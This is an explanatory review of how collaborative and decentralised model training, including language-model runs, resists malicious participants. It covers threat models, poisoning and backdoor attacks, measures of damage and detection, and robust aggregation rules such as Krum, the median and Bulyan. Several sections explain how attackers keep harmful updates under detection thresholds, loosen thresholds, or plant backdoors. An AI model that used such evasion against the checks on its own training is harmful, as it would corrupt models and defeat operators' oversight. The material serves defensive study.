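# Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Machine Learning When Anyone Can Join

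## How several parties train one model

In collaborative training, several parties contribute work to one machine learning model or to a set of linked models. The parties may be hospitals, companies, phone owners or strangers with a spare graphics card, and they need not trust one another. Some groups train this way because they cannot share their data. *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital that has seen too few lung cancer patients to train an accurate detector alone, so it joins other hospitals while each keeps its scans to itself. Other groups do it because no member owns enough hardware. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports training a language model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines. Most of these machines had consumer graphics cards, and machines joined and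 left throughout the training.

In either case, people outside the organiser's control influence what the model learns, and some of them may want to damage it. Training over the internet is still small compared with training at the largest companies. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI estimates that such training is growing about twentyfold a year, but considers it unlikely to match the computing power of the leading developers this decade.

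### One training step

A model uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. In each step, the model processes some examples, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong its outputs are. Calculus then gives the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each parameter were increased slightly on its own. Each parameter is moved a small distance against its gradient to reduce the loss.

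Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, and multiplies its input by θ. For the input 2, the right answer is 6. With θ = 2, the model outputs 4, and if the loss is the squared error, it is (4 − 6)² = 4. The gradient is −8, so a larger θ would lower the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the change. With a learning rate of 0.05, θ goes from 2 to 2 + 0.05 × 8 = 2.4, and the loss drops to 1.44. Training a language model repeats this process many times with billions of parameters.

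In centralised training, one operator owns the data, the machines and the code. The chips sit together and exchange results several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 chips, and Avraham and colleagues cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them caused by faulty processors or memory. These were accidents, and Meta could replace a faulty chip and resume from a saved copy of the model.

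### The loop and its formula

Collaborative training spreads the same work over several parties. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, describe it as a loop. Participants train locally on their own data, they share what they have computed, and then a server or the participants themselves aggregate the results, which means combining them into one change to the model. The next round starts from the changed model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, write a round as

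θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α Σₖ wₖ Δₖ

where

- θₜ₋₁ and θₜ stand for all the model's parameters before and after round t;
- k numbers the participants from 1 to K, and Σₖ means a sum over all of them;
- Δₖ is the update that participant k proposes;
- wₖ is the weight of that update in the sum (the weights usually add up to 1);
- α is the learning rate.

The minus sign is there because Δₖ, like a gradient, points towards higher loss. An update can be the gradient from a single step, but over slow internet links it is more often a pseudo-gradient. To compute one, the participant takes several steps on its own copy of the model, then subtracts its final parameters from its initial ones. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, had each participant take 30 steps per round and compress the result more than 146-fold before sending it. The recipient sees only the net effect of the 30 steps.

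If α is 1, the pseudo-gradient formula averages the participants' models. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) built their method on this averaging in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, and tested when it works. They trained two small networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits and averaged the parameters. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Participants therefore begin each round from a shared copy of the model.

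The formula doesn't specify how to choose the weights, which matter a good deal for robustness. McMahan and colleagues set wₖ to participant k's share of all the training examples. In the 2025 system of Lidin and colleagues, a validator (a party that scores contributions before they count) ranks the participants. The top fifteen each get a weight of 1/15, and the rest get zero. The aggregation rule is the function that turns the updates into one change, and in both systems it starts from a weighted average.

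### Four things participants can send

In federated learning, a term that McMahan and colleagues introduced, participants send updates to a central server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical round on phones. The server picks a sample of phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi, and sends them the current model. Each phone trains on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates to change the model. A round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and a model needs 500 to 10,000 rounds. When the participants are organisations, there may be as few as two. The server's operator still runs the aggregation, as in centralised training, but it owns neither the data nor the participants' machines, so it cannot look at the examples behind a suspicious update.

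A peer-to-peer system has no server, and participants send updates or parameters to each other. Each participant takes a local training step, then averages its parameters with those of a few neighbours in the network. Avent and colleagues note that there is no single current version of the model, only many copies that gradually converge. Somebody still has to choose the model and the training settings, but no party receives every contribution, so there is no obvious place to check them all. Covenant-72B falls between these two designs. Participants upload their updates to online storage, a validator picks which ones count, and every participant downloads those and combines them in the same way.

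Both designs require each participant to be able to hold the whole model. When participants cannot, the organiser can cut the model into pipeline stages (blocks of consecutive layers) and give each participant one block. The *Agora* run used seven stages. A participant in the first stage runs a piece of text through its layers and produces activations, the intermediate results that the next stage takes as input. The last stage computes the loss, and gradients then travel back along the same route. Large data centres also split models this way, but the operator runs every stage.

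Here, a bad activation goes straight into another participant's computation, whereas a server would mix a bad update with good ones. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL* that the error can grow from stage to stage and become visible only several stages later, where an honest participant may be suspected. In *Agora*, several participants held copies of the same stage, and the system periodically averaged those copies, so a malicious participant could corrupt the model through the averaging as well as through the activations it sent.

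The last arrangement is used in reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which a model attempts problems, a checker scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers can take most of the computing, so it is a natural job to give to outsiders. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which untrusted contributors generated the answers, validators checked that the right model had produced them, and trusted central machines computed the updates. Compared with centralised training, the operator gave up control of how some of the training data was produced but kept control of the parameters.

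Shared reinforcement learning can also do without a central trainer. In *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025), each participant trains its own model and shares questions and answers as plain text, from which the others sample, producing a set of linked models. In a test with eight small models, total reward was 94% higher when half of each model's training material came from the others than when each trained alone. With three quarters from the others, the gain was smaller and performance fluctuated. Amico and colleagues attribute this partly to weak models' answers holding back strong models. No participant in the test was malicious, which suggests that shared text alone can affect how other participants' models train.

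### Who may join

The distance between machines is a separate issue from trust between their owners. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a training run over several of their own sites from communities that train over the internet without central control. The companies still own everything, so their position is close to ordinary centralised training.

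When outsiders take part, membership may be whitelisted or open. Under whitelisted membership, an organiser approves each participant. Open participation, which many sources call permissionless, requires neither approval nor proof of identity, so it allows Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many participants. Lidin and colleagues report that two earlier internet-trained models, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, came from whitelisted groups. They describe Covenant-72B as open to anyone, though they expected each participant to bring at least eight high-end data-centre chips.

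Open runs can still reserve some steps for trusted machines. *Agora* describes itself as permissionless, but an operator-run gatekeeper checked every machine's software before admitting it, and only the operator's machines did the averaging. In INTELLECT-2, trusted machines similarly computed the updates.

### Malicious participants and honest differences

A malicious participant, or "Byzantine" participant in the older term from distributed computing, may send anything. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) also assume that such participants know what everyone else is sending and can coordinate. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic. A defence that works against these attackers also works against weaker ones and against machines that break.

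In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model worse in general or to stop training altogether. An attacker may instead plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learns to label green cars as birds whenever a small visual mark appears in the picture. The classifier works as before on ordinary pictures, so testing its overall accuracy may not reveal the backdoor. The two kinds of attack can overlap, because a backdoor ruins accuracy across the whole test if every test image contains the trigger.

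Honest participants can also send unusual updates, because their data are often heterogeneous, meaning that they differ in kind from one participant to another. For example, photographs of kangaroos come mostly from Australia and from zoos, and some emoji are popular with only one group of phone users. Updates computed from such data point in different directions, so an unusual update may come from an attacker or from the only participant with pictures of kangaroos. An organiser who supplies the data can reduce the problem by giving everyone similar samples, but this isn't possible for a hospital network or a phone keyboard. Lidin and colleagues rely on similar samples in their 2025 system, where they expect valid updates to have roughly the same size.

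### Why a plain average is fragile

Suppose ten participants train a model with one parameter, and each update has a weight of one tenth. Nine are honest and send 1.0. If the tenth also sent 1.0, the average would be 1.0 and the parameter would fall by α. The tenth wants the parameter to rise by α, which requires an average of −1, so it sends −19. The average is then (9 − 19)/10 = −1.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single malicious participant can make a weighted sum equal any value it chooses, whatever the fixed weights, as long as none is zero. The attacker subtracts the others' weighted contributions from its target and divides the result by its own weight, repeating this for each parameter. Adding honest participants does not help, because the attacker only has to send a larger number. With a hundred participants instead of ten, −199 has the same effect as −19. The attacker also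 does not need to know the others' contributions exactly. If the nine honest participants had sent 0.9 each instead of the expected 1.0, the −19 would have produced an average of −1.09, which misses the target slightly but still moves the model in the wrong direction.

An update of −19 stands out among nine updates of 1, and the obvious remedy is to limit the size of each update. Lidin and colleagues scale every update to the same length before averaging. In the example, this turns −19 into −1 and makes the average 0.8, so training slows down but keeps its direction. Robust aggregation rules, such as taking the median instead of the average, are meant to reduce the attacker's influence further. Scaling alone does not protect against a party that controls most of the participants. If one party controlled six of the ten and each sent −1, the average would be (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2, and the parameter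 would again move in the wrong direction.

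## What an attacker controls and how damage and detection are measured

Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker controls. With ten participants, for example, scaling every update to the same length worked against one malicious participant but failed against six. A claim that a system is robust therefore means little without a description of the attacker. It also needs measures of damage and detection, because an attack that obviously ruins a model requires a different response from one that makes it slightly worse for months.

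### What the attacker controls

Papers report the malicious share more often than any other attacker capability. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compares the shares used in research with those its authors consider plausible for services that run on phones. Papers on the leading attacks assumed that the attacker controls up to 25% of participants, and papers on defences assumed up to 50%. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. At the paper's price of about $25 each, buying them would cost over $6 billion. An insider at the app's developer might reach such a share for less money, but would probably control the server as well. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% plausible for an attacker who only tampers with data, and 0.01% for one who breaks into devices. These limits depend on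 the operator keeping fake accounts out, so they don't apply when anyone can join.

An attacker's share of all participants can also differ from its share in a given round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, consider a system with 100 participants that picks ten at random each round. An attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of holding at least four of the ten places in a given round.

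The attacker's position in the training loop determines what it can corrupt:

- Training data. The attacker changes the examples on a device, for instance by swapping their labels, and the ordinary software then computes the update. This restricts what the attacker can send. If part of a model computes max(x, y), the gradient of that part with respect to x is always 0 or 1, and no choice of data will make it 50.
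- The update. An attacker who controls the software can simply write 50 in that place.
- A pipeline stage. The attacker sends false activations forwards or false gradients backwards. Dolatabadi and colleagues tried both without any checks, with a quarter of the participants in each stage malicious. Sending zeros in place of activations raised the final loss from 3.8 to 11.8, while sending zeros in place of gradients raised it only to 3.9.
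- Generated answers. A malicious contributor to a run like INTELLECT-2 would resemble one who tampers with data, since it supplies training material but no updates.
- A checking role. A malicious validator could accept an accomplice's updates and reject honest ones. Many evaluations rule this out. Dolatabadi and colleagues assume honest checkers, and Raynal and Troncoso leave out malicious servers because a server can already change the model however it likes.

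An attacker's capabilities also include what they know about the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of colluding attackers, grades this knowledge in four levels: no access, black-box access (the attacker sees only outputs), grey-box access (partial knowledge), and white-box access (the attacker sees the parameters). Someone who tampers with the photographs on a phone may have no access to the model, whereas every participant in Covenant-72B had a full copy.

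Some attacks also need to know the honest participants' updates. Chen and colleagues consider this unrealistic in federated learning, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest participant and might then miss the deadline. But Raynal and Troncoso note that the attacker can use updates from earlier rounds as estimates, with little loss of effect. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the attacker also knows the defence's aggregation rule and its threshold. They follow a principle from cryptography, usually credited to Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

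An attacker may act once or throughout training. Swapping labels before training starts is a one-off attack, and its effect may fade. An attacker who is present in every round can watch the model and adjust the attack. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, organisations may take part continuously, but phones rarely can. If the server picks 10% of phones at random each round, a given phone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being picked for five particular rounds in a row.

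Malicious participants can coordinate within a round, for example by each sending a moderate update in the same direction instead of one participant sending an enormous update. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that they can also coordinate across rounds, so a check that compares only the updates from a single round could miss an attack spread over several.

The last capability is computing power. Designing a harmful contribution can take much more computation than producing an honest one. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a method that needed about ten days to design poisoned data for part of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A phone could not do this within a training round, although an attacker with their own servers might prepare the data in advance.

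### Measuring damage

Damage is the difference between a training run with the attacker and one without. For an untargeted attack, researchers usually report the change in loss or accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues take the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round without the attack and subtract the highest it reaches with it. This measure suits an operator who keeps the best saved copy of the model, but it would miss the damage if the model did well halfway through and then collapsed. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the drop over the last 10% of rounds.

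Outside the laboratory, the operator has only one run and nothing to compare it with. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a handwriting model that would reach 85% accuracy without an attack but reaches between 78% and 82% with one. Its operator might well conclude that 82% is the highest accuracy the model can reach.

A single average can also hide a useless model. Raynal and Troncoso trained models to predict diabetes with ten participants, two of them malicious, and tried three robust aggregation rules. Every model predicted "no diabetes" for every patient. Most patients in the test did not have diabetes, so the error rate still settled at 32%, which matched the best result of the study whose set-up they had copied and made the defences appear to work. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting accuracy for each class of answer and for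 each participant, since an attack may ruin the model for a few participants while leaving the average almost unchanged.

For a backdoor, the main measure is the attack success rate, the fraction of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. Many papers report it for the final round only. If the rate swings between 20% and 100% from one round to the next, the final figure depends on when training stops. Chen and colleagues therefore report the average rate over the last 10% of rounds, how much it varies, and the accuracy on ordinary inputs. In one of their tests, on shopping records, a backdoor reached a high success rate when a particular share of participants was malicious, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, so an operator would be unlikely to deploy the model.

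Persistence is the attack's success rate after the attacker stops and honest training continues. It matters most when the attacker can participate only briefly, or when someone plans to train the finished model further. A backdoor that disappears after a few honest rounds is a much smaller problem than one that survives to release.

Wasted compute is easy to overlook because the final model may still be good. Khan and colleagues describe FLDetector, a defence that stops training when it finds a malicious participant, removes that participant and starts again. If it finds the attacker in round 80 of 100, the group loses 80 rounds of work. An attacker who could rejoin under new names might therefore prevent a run from ever finishing by getting caught repeatedly. The compute used for checks should also be counted. According to Dolatabadi and colleagues, repeating participants' computations to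 verify them would take half of the system's resources.

### Measuring detection

Suppose that a system has 100 participants, of whom 2 are malicious. A check flags 90% of malicious participants and 1% of honest ones. On average it flags 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 malicious participants and 98 × 0.01 = 0.98 honest ones. The usual measures are then:

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of malicious participants that the check flags | 90% |
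| False-positive rate | Share of honest participants that the check flags | 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged participants that are malicious | 1.8 / 2.78 ≈ 65% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | about 75% |
| Rounds until exclusion | Time from the first malicious act to removal | depends on the rule for exclusion |

About 35% of the flagged participants are honest, even though the check wrongly flags only 1% of honest participants. There are 49 times as many honest participants as malicious ones, so even a low error rate among them produces many of the flags. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy.

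Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a harsher case, a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one ordinary record in 100,000 still gives about one false alarm for every two real ones. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would look at the alarms at that rate. Erbacher (2022) revisited the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and found that it still held.

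The base rate also makes published detection scores hard to transfer to other systems. With 20 malicious participants out of 100, the same check would flag 18 of them and 0.8 honest participants, so its precision would be 96% instead of 65%. Khan and colleagues describe 20% as a common setting in experiments. Precision and F1 from such a test would be much lower in a system with fewer attackers, even if the check worked equally well. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the share of attackers in this way, so a report that gives both lets readers calculate precision for the share they expect.

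False flags also accumulate over rounds. If the 1% rate applies independently in each round, an honest participant has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of going 100 rounds without a flag. About 62 of the 98 honest participants would be flagged at least once, so a system that expelled people at the first flag would lose most of its participants.

The obvious remedy is to wait for more evidence before expelling a participant. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such policies for computer networks. SENTINEL, a system by Dolatabadi and colleagues, bans a participant immediately for an extreme deviation but otherwise only after five violations. In the example, a five-flag rule would expel about 0.3% of honest participants over 100 rounds, while a malicious participant with a 90% chance of being flagged each round would last between five and six rounds on average.

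This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when participants hold different kinds of data. The only participant with pictures of kangaroos may look unusual in every round, so waiting for repeated violations would only delay its expulsion. Tolerating some violations can also help an attacker. SENTINEL takes one violation off a participant's count after 100 clean steps in a row, so someone who deviated mildly and rarely enough could keep committing violations indefinitely without the count reaching five.

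### Noticing an attack and finding the attacker

The measures in the table concern identifying the right participant, which an operator may be unable to do even after noticing an attack. If accuracy drops sharply overnight, the operator can return to a saved copy of the model. But an operator who checks only the combined result of 50 updates can't tell whom to exclude, or whether the cause was an attack or a broken machine. Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. This protects privacy but hides the individual updates that would help find the attacker.

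SENTINEL places a trusted checker between each pair of consecutive pipeline stages so that honest participants aren't blamed for earlier errors. When a checker flags a participant, it signals the checkers further along to treat anomalies in the same batch as inherited. Without trusted machines at every boundary, the system would need another way to trace an error to its source.

A defense may identify attackers correctly but too late to prevent damage. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested an attack that added subtle noise to the gradients in a pipeline. In one version, SENTINEL accused no honest participant and caught 79% of the malicious ones, but a ban took about 230 steps on average and the final loss was 3.95 instead of 3.82. When the attackers flipped the sign of a random 1% of the values in their gradients, SENTINEL caught none of them, and the loss was 3.99. The two attacks did similar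 damage despite the large difference in recall, so detection scores can't replace measuring the damage directly.

### The greatest damage that passes the checks

The quantity that combines the two is undetected damage, the harm that an attacker can do while still passing the checks. Raynal and Troncoso describe a typical check as a score and a threshold: the system computes a score R for each update and accepts the update if R stays within the threshold δ. For a whole training run, the greatest undetected damage is

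D*(δ) = max D(a) over all a in A, subject to Rₜ(a) ≤ δ in every round t

where

- a is a strategy, meaning everything that the malicious participants do from the first round to the last;
- A is the set of strategies that the attacker's capabilities allow;
- D(a) is the damage, for example the final loss with the attack minus the final loss without it;
- Rₜ(a) is the highest score that any malicious contribution receives in round t.

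In the earlier example, ten participants train a single parameter, and nine of them send 1.0. If the check rejects any update that differs from 1.0 by more than 0.5, the most harmful update that passes is 0.5, which lowers the average from 1.0 to 0.95. With a threshold of 3, the attacker could send −2 and lower the average to 0.7. Either threshold would reject the −19 that reversed the direction of training.

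A loss of 0.05 per round can accumulate. Raynal and Troncoso point out that deviations of at most δ can add up to δτ over τ rounds. In the example, averaging divides this by ten, so after 100 rounds at the tighter threshold the attacker has shifted the sum of the averages by 5. With one parameter this only slows training, but in a model with billions of parameters, a long series of small steps could lead towards a version with a backdoor.

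A smaller δ reduces the damage but also rejects more honest updates, especially when data are heterogeneous. If honest updates ranged from 0 to 2 instead of all being 1.0, a threshold of 0.5 would exclude many of them. Raynal and Troncoso argue that a participant who could identify harmful updates perfectly would have nothing left to learn from the others. A fair comparison of two checks therefore uses the same false alarm rate for both. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed this for factories and power grids in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. At the same false alarm rate, the better detector is the one that allows less damage by an attacker who knows about it and stays undetected.

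An experiment on a room-sized water treatment plant compared two types of check, both set to a false-alarm probability of 1%. One looked at each sensor reading separately, and the other added up deviations over time. In one attack, a pump that doses the water with acid kept running while its reported status was off. Only the check that added up deviations raised an alarm. Adding up deviations also works in the one-parameter example. Suppose a running total grows each round by the size of the deviation minus an allowance of 0.2, never falls below zero, and triggers an alarm above 3. An attacker who deviates by 0.5 each round triggers the alarm in the eleventh round. An attacker who knows the rule can deviate by 0.2 every round without triggering it, but this lowers the average by only 0.02 per round instead of 0.05. However, an honest participant's next update is much harder to predict than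 the behavior of a water tank, which follows known physics.

The maximum covers every strategy open to the attacker, including those designed to evade the check, so an evaluation must let the attacker adapt. Urbina and colleagues also launched several random attacks on the water plant, and the check that added up deviations would have detected 100% of them. That rate reflects how easy the attacks were to detect more than how good the detector was. Yet about 40% of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed relied on simple attacks, such as random noise or swapped labels.

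Shejwalkar and colleagues build the adaptation into their attacks. In each round, their attacker looks for the update that moves the aggregate furthest from its honest value after the aggregation rule has been applied. This is an imperfect one-round substitute for D*, because the largest shift in the parameters need not cause the largest rise in loss, and the best plan for one round need not be the best for the whole run. An attacker may also be able to loosen the check first. Raynal and Troncoso studied a rule that sets its threshold from the disagreement among participants. Their attacker sent updates that increased this disagreement, which almost tripled the threshold and allowed later attacks to proceed three times as fast.

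Even a test with an adaptive attacker gives only a lower bound on D*, because someone may later find a more damaging attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested an attacker who tracked the same moving average as SENTINEL and drifted slowly away from it. SENTINEL caught every such participant, which is encouraging but is little evidence that it would catch attackers using other strategies. An upper bound requires a proof. Dolatabadi and colleagues also proved that if fewer than half of the participants in each stage are malicious and the threshold stays fixed, undetected participants can shift the point where training settles only by an amount proportional to the threshold. The system in their experiments keeps recalculating its threshold during training, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

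## Proofs about combining updates from untrusted participants

A proof about an aggregation rule covers every attack that the proof's assumptions allow. Most of these proofs assume that n participants each send a complete update in every round, that at most f of them are malicious, and that an honest server combines the updates. Blanchard and colleagues proved that any fixed weighted sum fails against a single malicious participant, so a robust rule must make each update's influence depend on the other updates.

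### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues show that if the server picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, it can withstand one malicious participant but not two. One attacker sends a huge update, which moves the average of all the updates far from the honest ones, and the other attacker sends that average. The sum of squared distances is always smallest at the average, so the server picks the second attacker's update.

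Krum, the rule they propose instead, ignores distant updates when it judges each one. The server takes three steps:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. The total is the update's score.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards all the others. If there is a tie, the participant with the lowest number wins.

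Suppose five participants, at most one of them malicious, train a model with one parameter. The honest updates are 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0, and the attacker sends −19. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 nearest neighbours, and returns the update with the lowest score. The nearest neighbours of 0.9 are 0.8 and 1.1, so its score is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The update 1.1 also scores 0.05, while 0.8 and 1.2 each score 0.10 and −19 scores about 788. Krum breaks the tie by returning 0.9 if its sender has a lower participant number than the sender of 1.1.

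The proof requires n > 2f + 2. An update has n − f − 2 neighbours, and at most f of them can be malicious, so this condition guarantees at least one honest neighbour. A malicious update far from the honest ones therefore always has a high score, no matter how many other malicious updates are close to it.

The other conditions are harder to meet. The honest updates must be independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient, which rules out heterogeneous data. Their typical distance from the true gradient, multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f, must also be smaller than the gradient itself. By the paper's formula, this factor is about 4 for five participants with one attacker, and about 23 for 51 participants with twelve attackers. Participants can reduce the distance by using more examples per update, but a hundred times as many examples reduces it only tenfold.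 The gradient also shrinks as the model approaches the best parameters, so with a fixed number of examples the guarantee stops holding late in training.

### The median and the trimmed mean

Two simpler rules treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value that participants propose for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2f. In the example, the rules return these values:

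| Rule | Attacker sends −19 | Attacker sends 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −3 | 0.96 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Krum | 0.9 | 0.8 |

By sending −19, the attacker can drag the average to −3 but the median only to 0.9. As long as honest participants are in the majority, the median always lies within the range of their values. However, sending 0.8 moves the median just as far as sending −19. It moves the plain average least and Krum most, because two identical updates are each other's nearest neighbours and so get low Krum scores. The harm per round is limited but hard to detect, because an honest participant also sent 0.8 in this round, and any check of the round's updates that rejected the attacker's would also reject the honest one.

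All of these rules fail once half of the participants are malicious. If five attackers faced the four honest participants, the median would be one of the attackers' values. A cleverer rule would not help, because if half of the updates are near 1 and half near −19, the server would receive the same numbers whichever half was honest. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) contains a theorem that the error of any rule can be arbitrarily large when more than half of the participants are malicious. The theorem takes the malicious share as given, but in an open system that share depends on how easily one party can create identities.

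### How much error remains

Below one half, researchers compare rules by a number called the robustness coefficient, κ. It is the smallest number for which

‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ · V

holds for every possible set of updates, where

- F is the output of the aggregation rule;
- x̄ is the average of the honest updates;
- ‖F − x̄‖² is the squared distance between the two;
- V is the average squared distance of the honest updates from x̄, so it measures how much they disagree.

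In the example, V is 0.025. The median differs from the honest average by 0.1, so the ratio of its squared error to V is 0.1² / 0.025 = 0.4. Krum's output of 0.8 gives a ratio of 1.6. The coefficient is the largest ratio that any attack on any set of honest updates could produce.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, proved new bounds on κ for Krum and the first ones for MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of using one. Many practitioners already preferred MultiKrum because it did better in experiments. No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). For a large number of participants, with MultiKrum averaging n − f updates, their formulas give:

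| Malicious share | Minimum for any rule | Krum | MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125 | 1.25 to 6.6 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2 to 8.7 | 2 to 5.8 |
| 40% | 2 | 5 to 17.5 | 2 to 17.3 |

At a 49% share the minimum is 24.5, and it grows without limit as the share approaches one half. A system that "tolerates up to half" can therefore have large errors well before the share reaches half. The ranges for Krum and MultiKrum leave the true worst case uncertain by a factor of three or more in most rows.

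Robust rules can lower accuracy even without an attacker, because they tend to discard rare but honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 16 honest participants on unbalanced data, in which half of the images showed the most common digit, a quarter showed the next, and so on. With Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates), the models learned only the two most common digits, so accuracy stopped at 75%, the share of images showing those digits. The trimmed mean didn't have this problem.

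### Small changes to many parameters

Distances behave differently in real models, which have far more than one parameter. Suppose a model has a million parameters and the honest values for each have a standard deviation of 0.1. An honest update then typically lies √1,000,000 × 0.1 = 100 away from the average. An attacker could send the exact average with one parameter changed by 100, which is a thousand standard deviations. Its distances would look like those of an honest update, so Krum could select it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault pointed out this weakness in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018).

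With n participants, of whom at most f are malicious, the Bulyan rule runs Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates and then, for each parameter, averages the selected values closest to the median. This removes an extreme value in a single parameter, but it only works if slightly less than a quarter of participants are malicious. An attacker can also still make a small change to every parameter. If an attacker can shift the median of each parameter by 0.1, a model with a million parameters moves a Euclidean distance of 100.

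Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) tested how much harm such small changes do in *A Little Is Enough*. Their attacker moves every parameter away from the honest average, but keeps it close enough that a few honest participants probably lie further out. The malicious participants all send the same values, and together with those few honest outliers they can form a majority on one side of the average. The attacker doesn't need to see anyone else's update when everyone trains on similar data, because it can estimate the average and the spread from the honest results of the participants it controls.

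The researchers trained a small image classifier with 51 participants on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Without an attack, the classifier reached 59.6% accuracy. In the untargeted attack, about 20% of participants were malicious and shifted each parameter by one standard deviation. In the backdoor attack, 24% were malicious and stayed within a fifth of a standard deviation. The backdoor's trigger was a bright square in the corner of the picture.

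| Rule | Accuracy lost to the untargeted attack (relative) | Backdoor success rate | Ordinary accuracy with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | 7% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 81% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 66% | 95% | 52.5% |

The plain average did best, as it did against 0.8 in the one-parameter example. It dilutes the malicious updates with all the honest ones, whereas Krum uses only one update, which may be malicious. With Krum, a malicious share of 5% reduced accuracy by a third. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its selection step can discard honest updates while keeping all the malicious ones, which raises the malicious share from 24% to as much as 48%.

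Averaging is still no defence. In another run on handwritten digits, the attackers made larger changes and the backdoor worked every time against the average. The classifier was also weak, so honest updates disagreed a lot and left the attacker plenty of room to deviate. On the easier digits, the untargeted attack did less damage, but the backdoor reached almost 100% against all three robust rules and reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. Theorems about κ offer little protection against backdoors because they concern how close training comes to a low loss on honest data, and a model with a backdoor can have a low loss. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate, open problem.

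### Why the server has to remember

A shift of one standard deviation is unremarkable in a single round. But if an attacker shifts a parameter by that much in the same direction every round, the shifts add up to 100 standard deviations after 100 rounds. The noise in honest updates mostly cancels out, adding up to only about 10 standard deviations over the same period.

Karimireddy and colleagues used this observation to prove a lower bound. If a method does not track which participant sent which update, then for some training problems its final loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least a constant times δσ²/μ, however long training continues. Here δ is the malicious share, σ² is the variance of the noise in honest gradients, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The bound applies to the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan.

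Their remedy has two parts. The first is momentum, which here means that each participant sends a running average of its gradients:

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁

where gₜ is the gradient in round t and β is a number slightly below 1. With β = 0.99, the running average covers roughly the last hundred gradients. If the spread in the one-parameter example were pure noise, momentum would shrink its standard deviation from about 0.16 to about 0.01. An attacker who kept sending 0.8 would then be far from everyone else.

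The server combines the running averages by centred clipping. It starts from a reference point v, normally the previous round's result, and computes

v + (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

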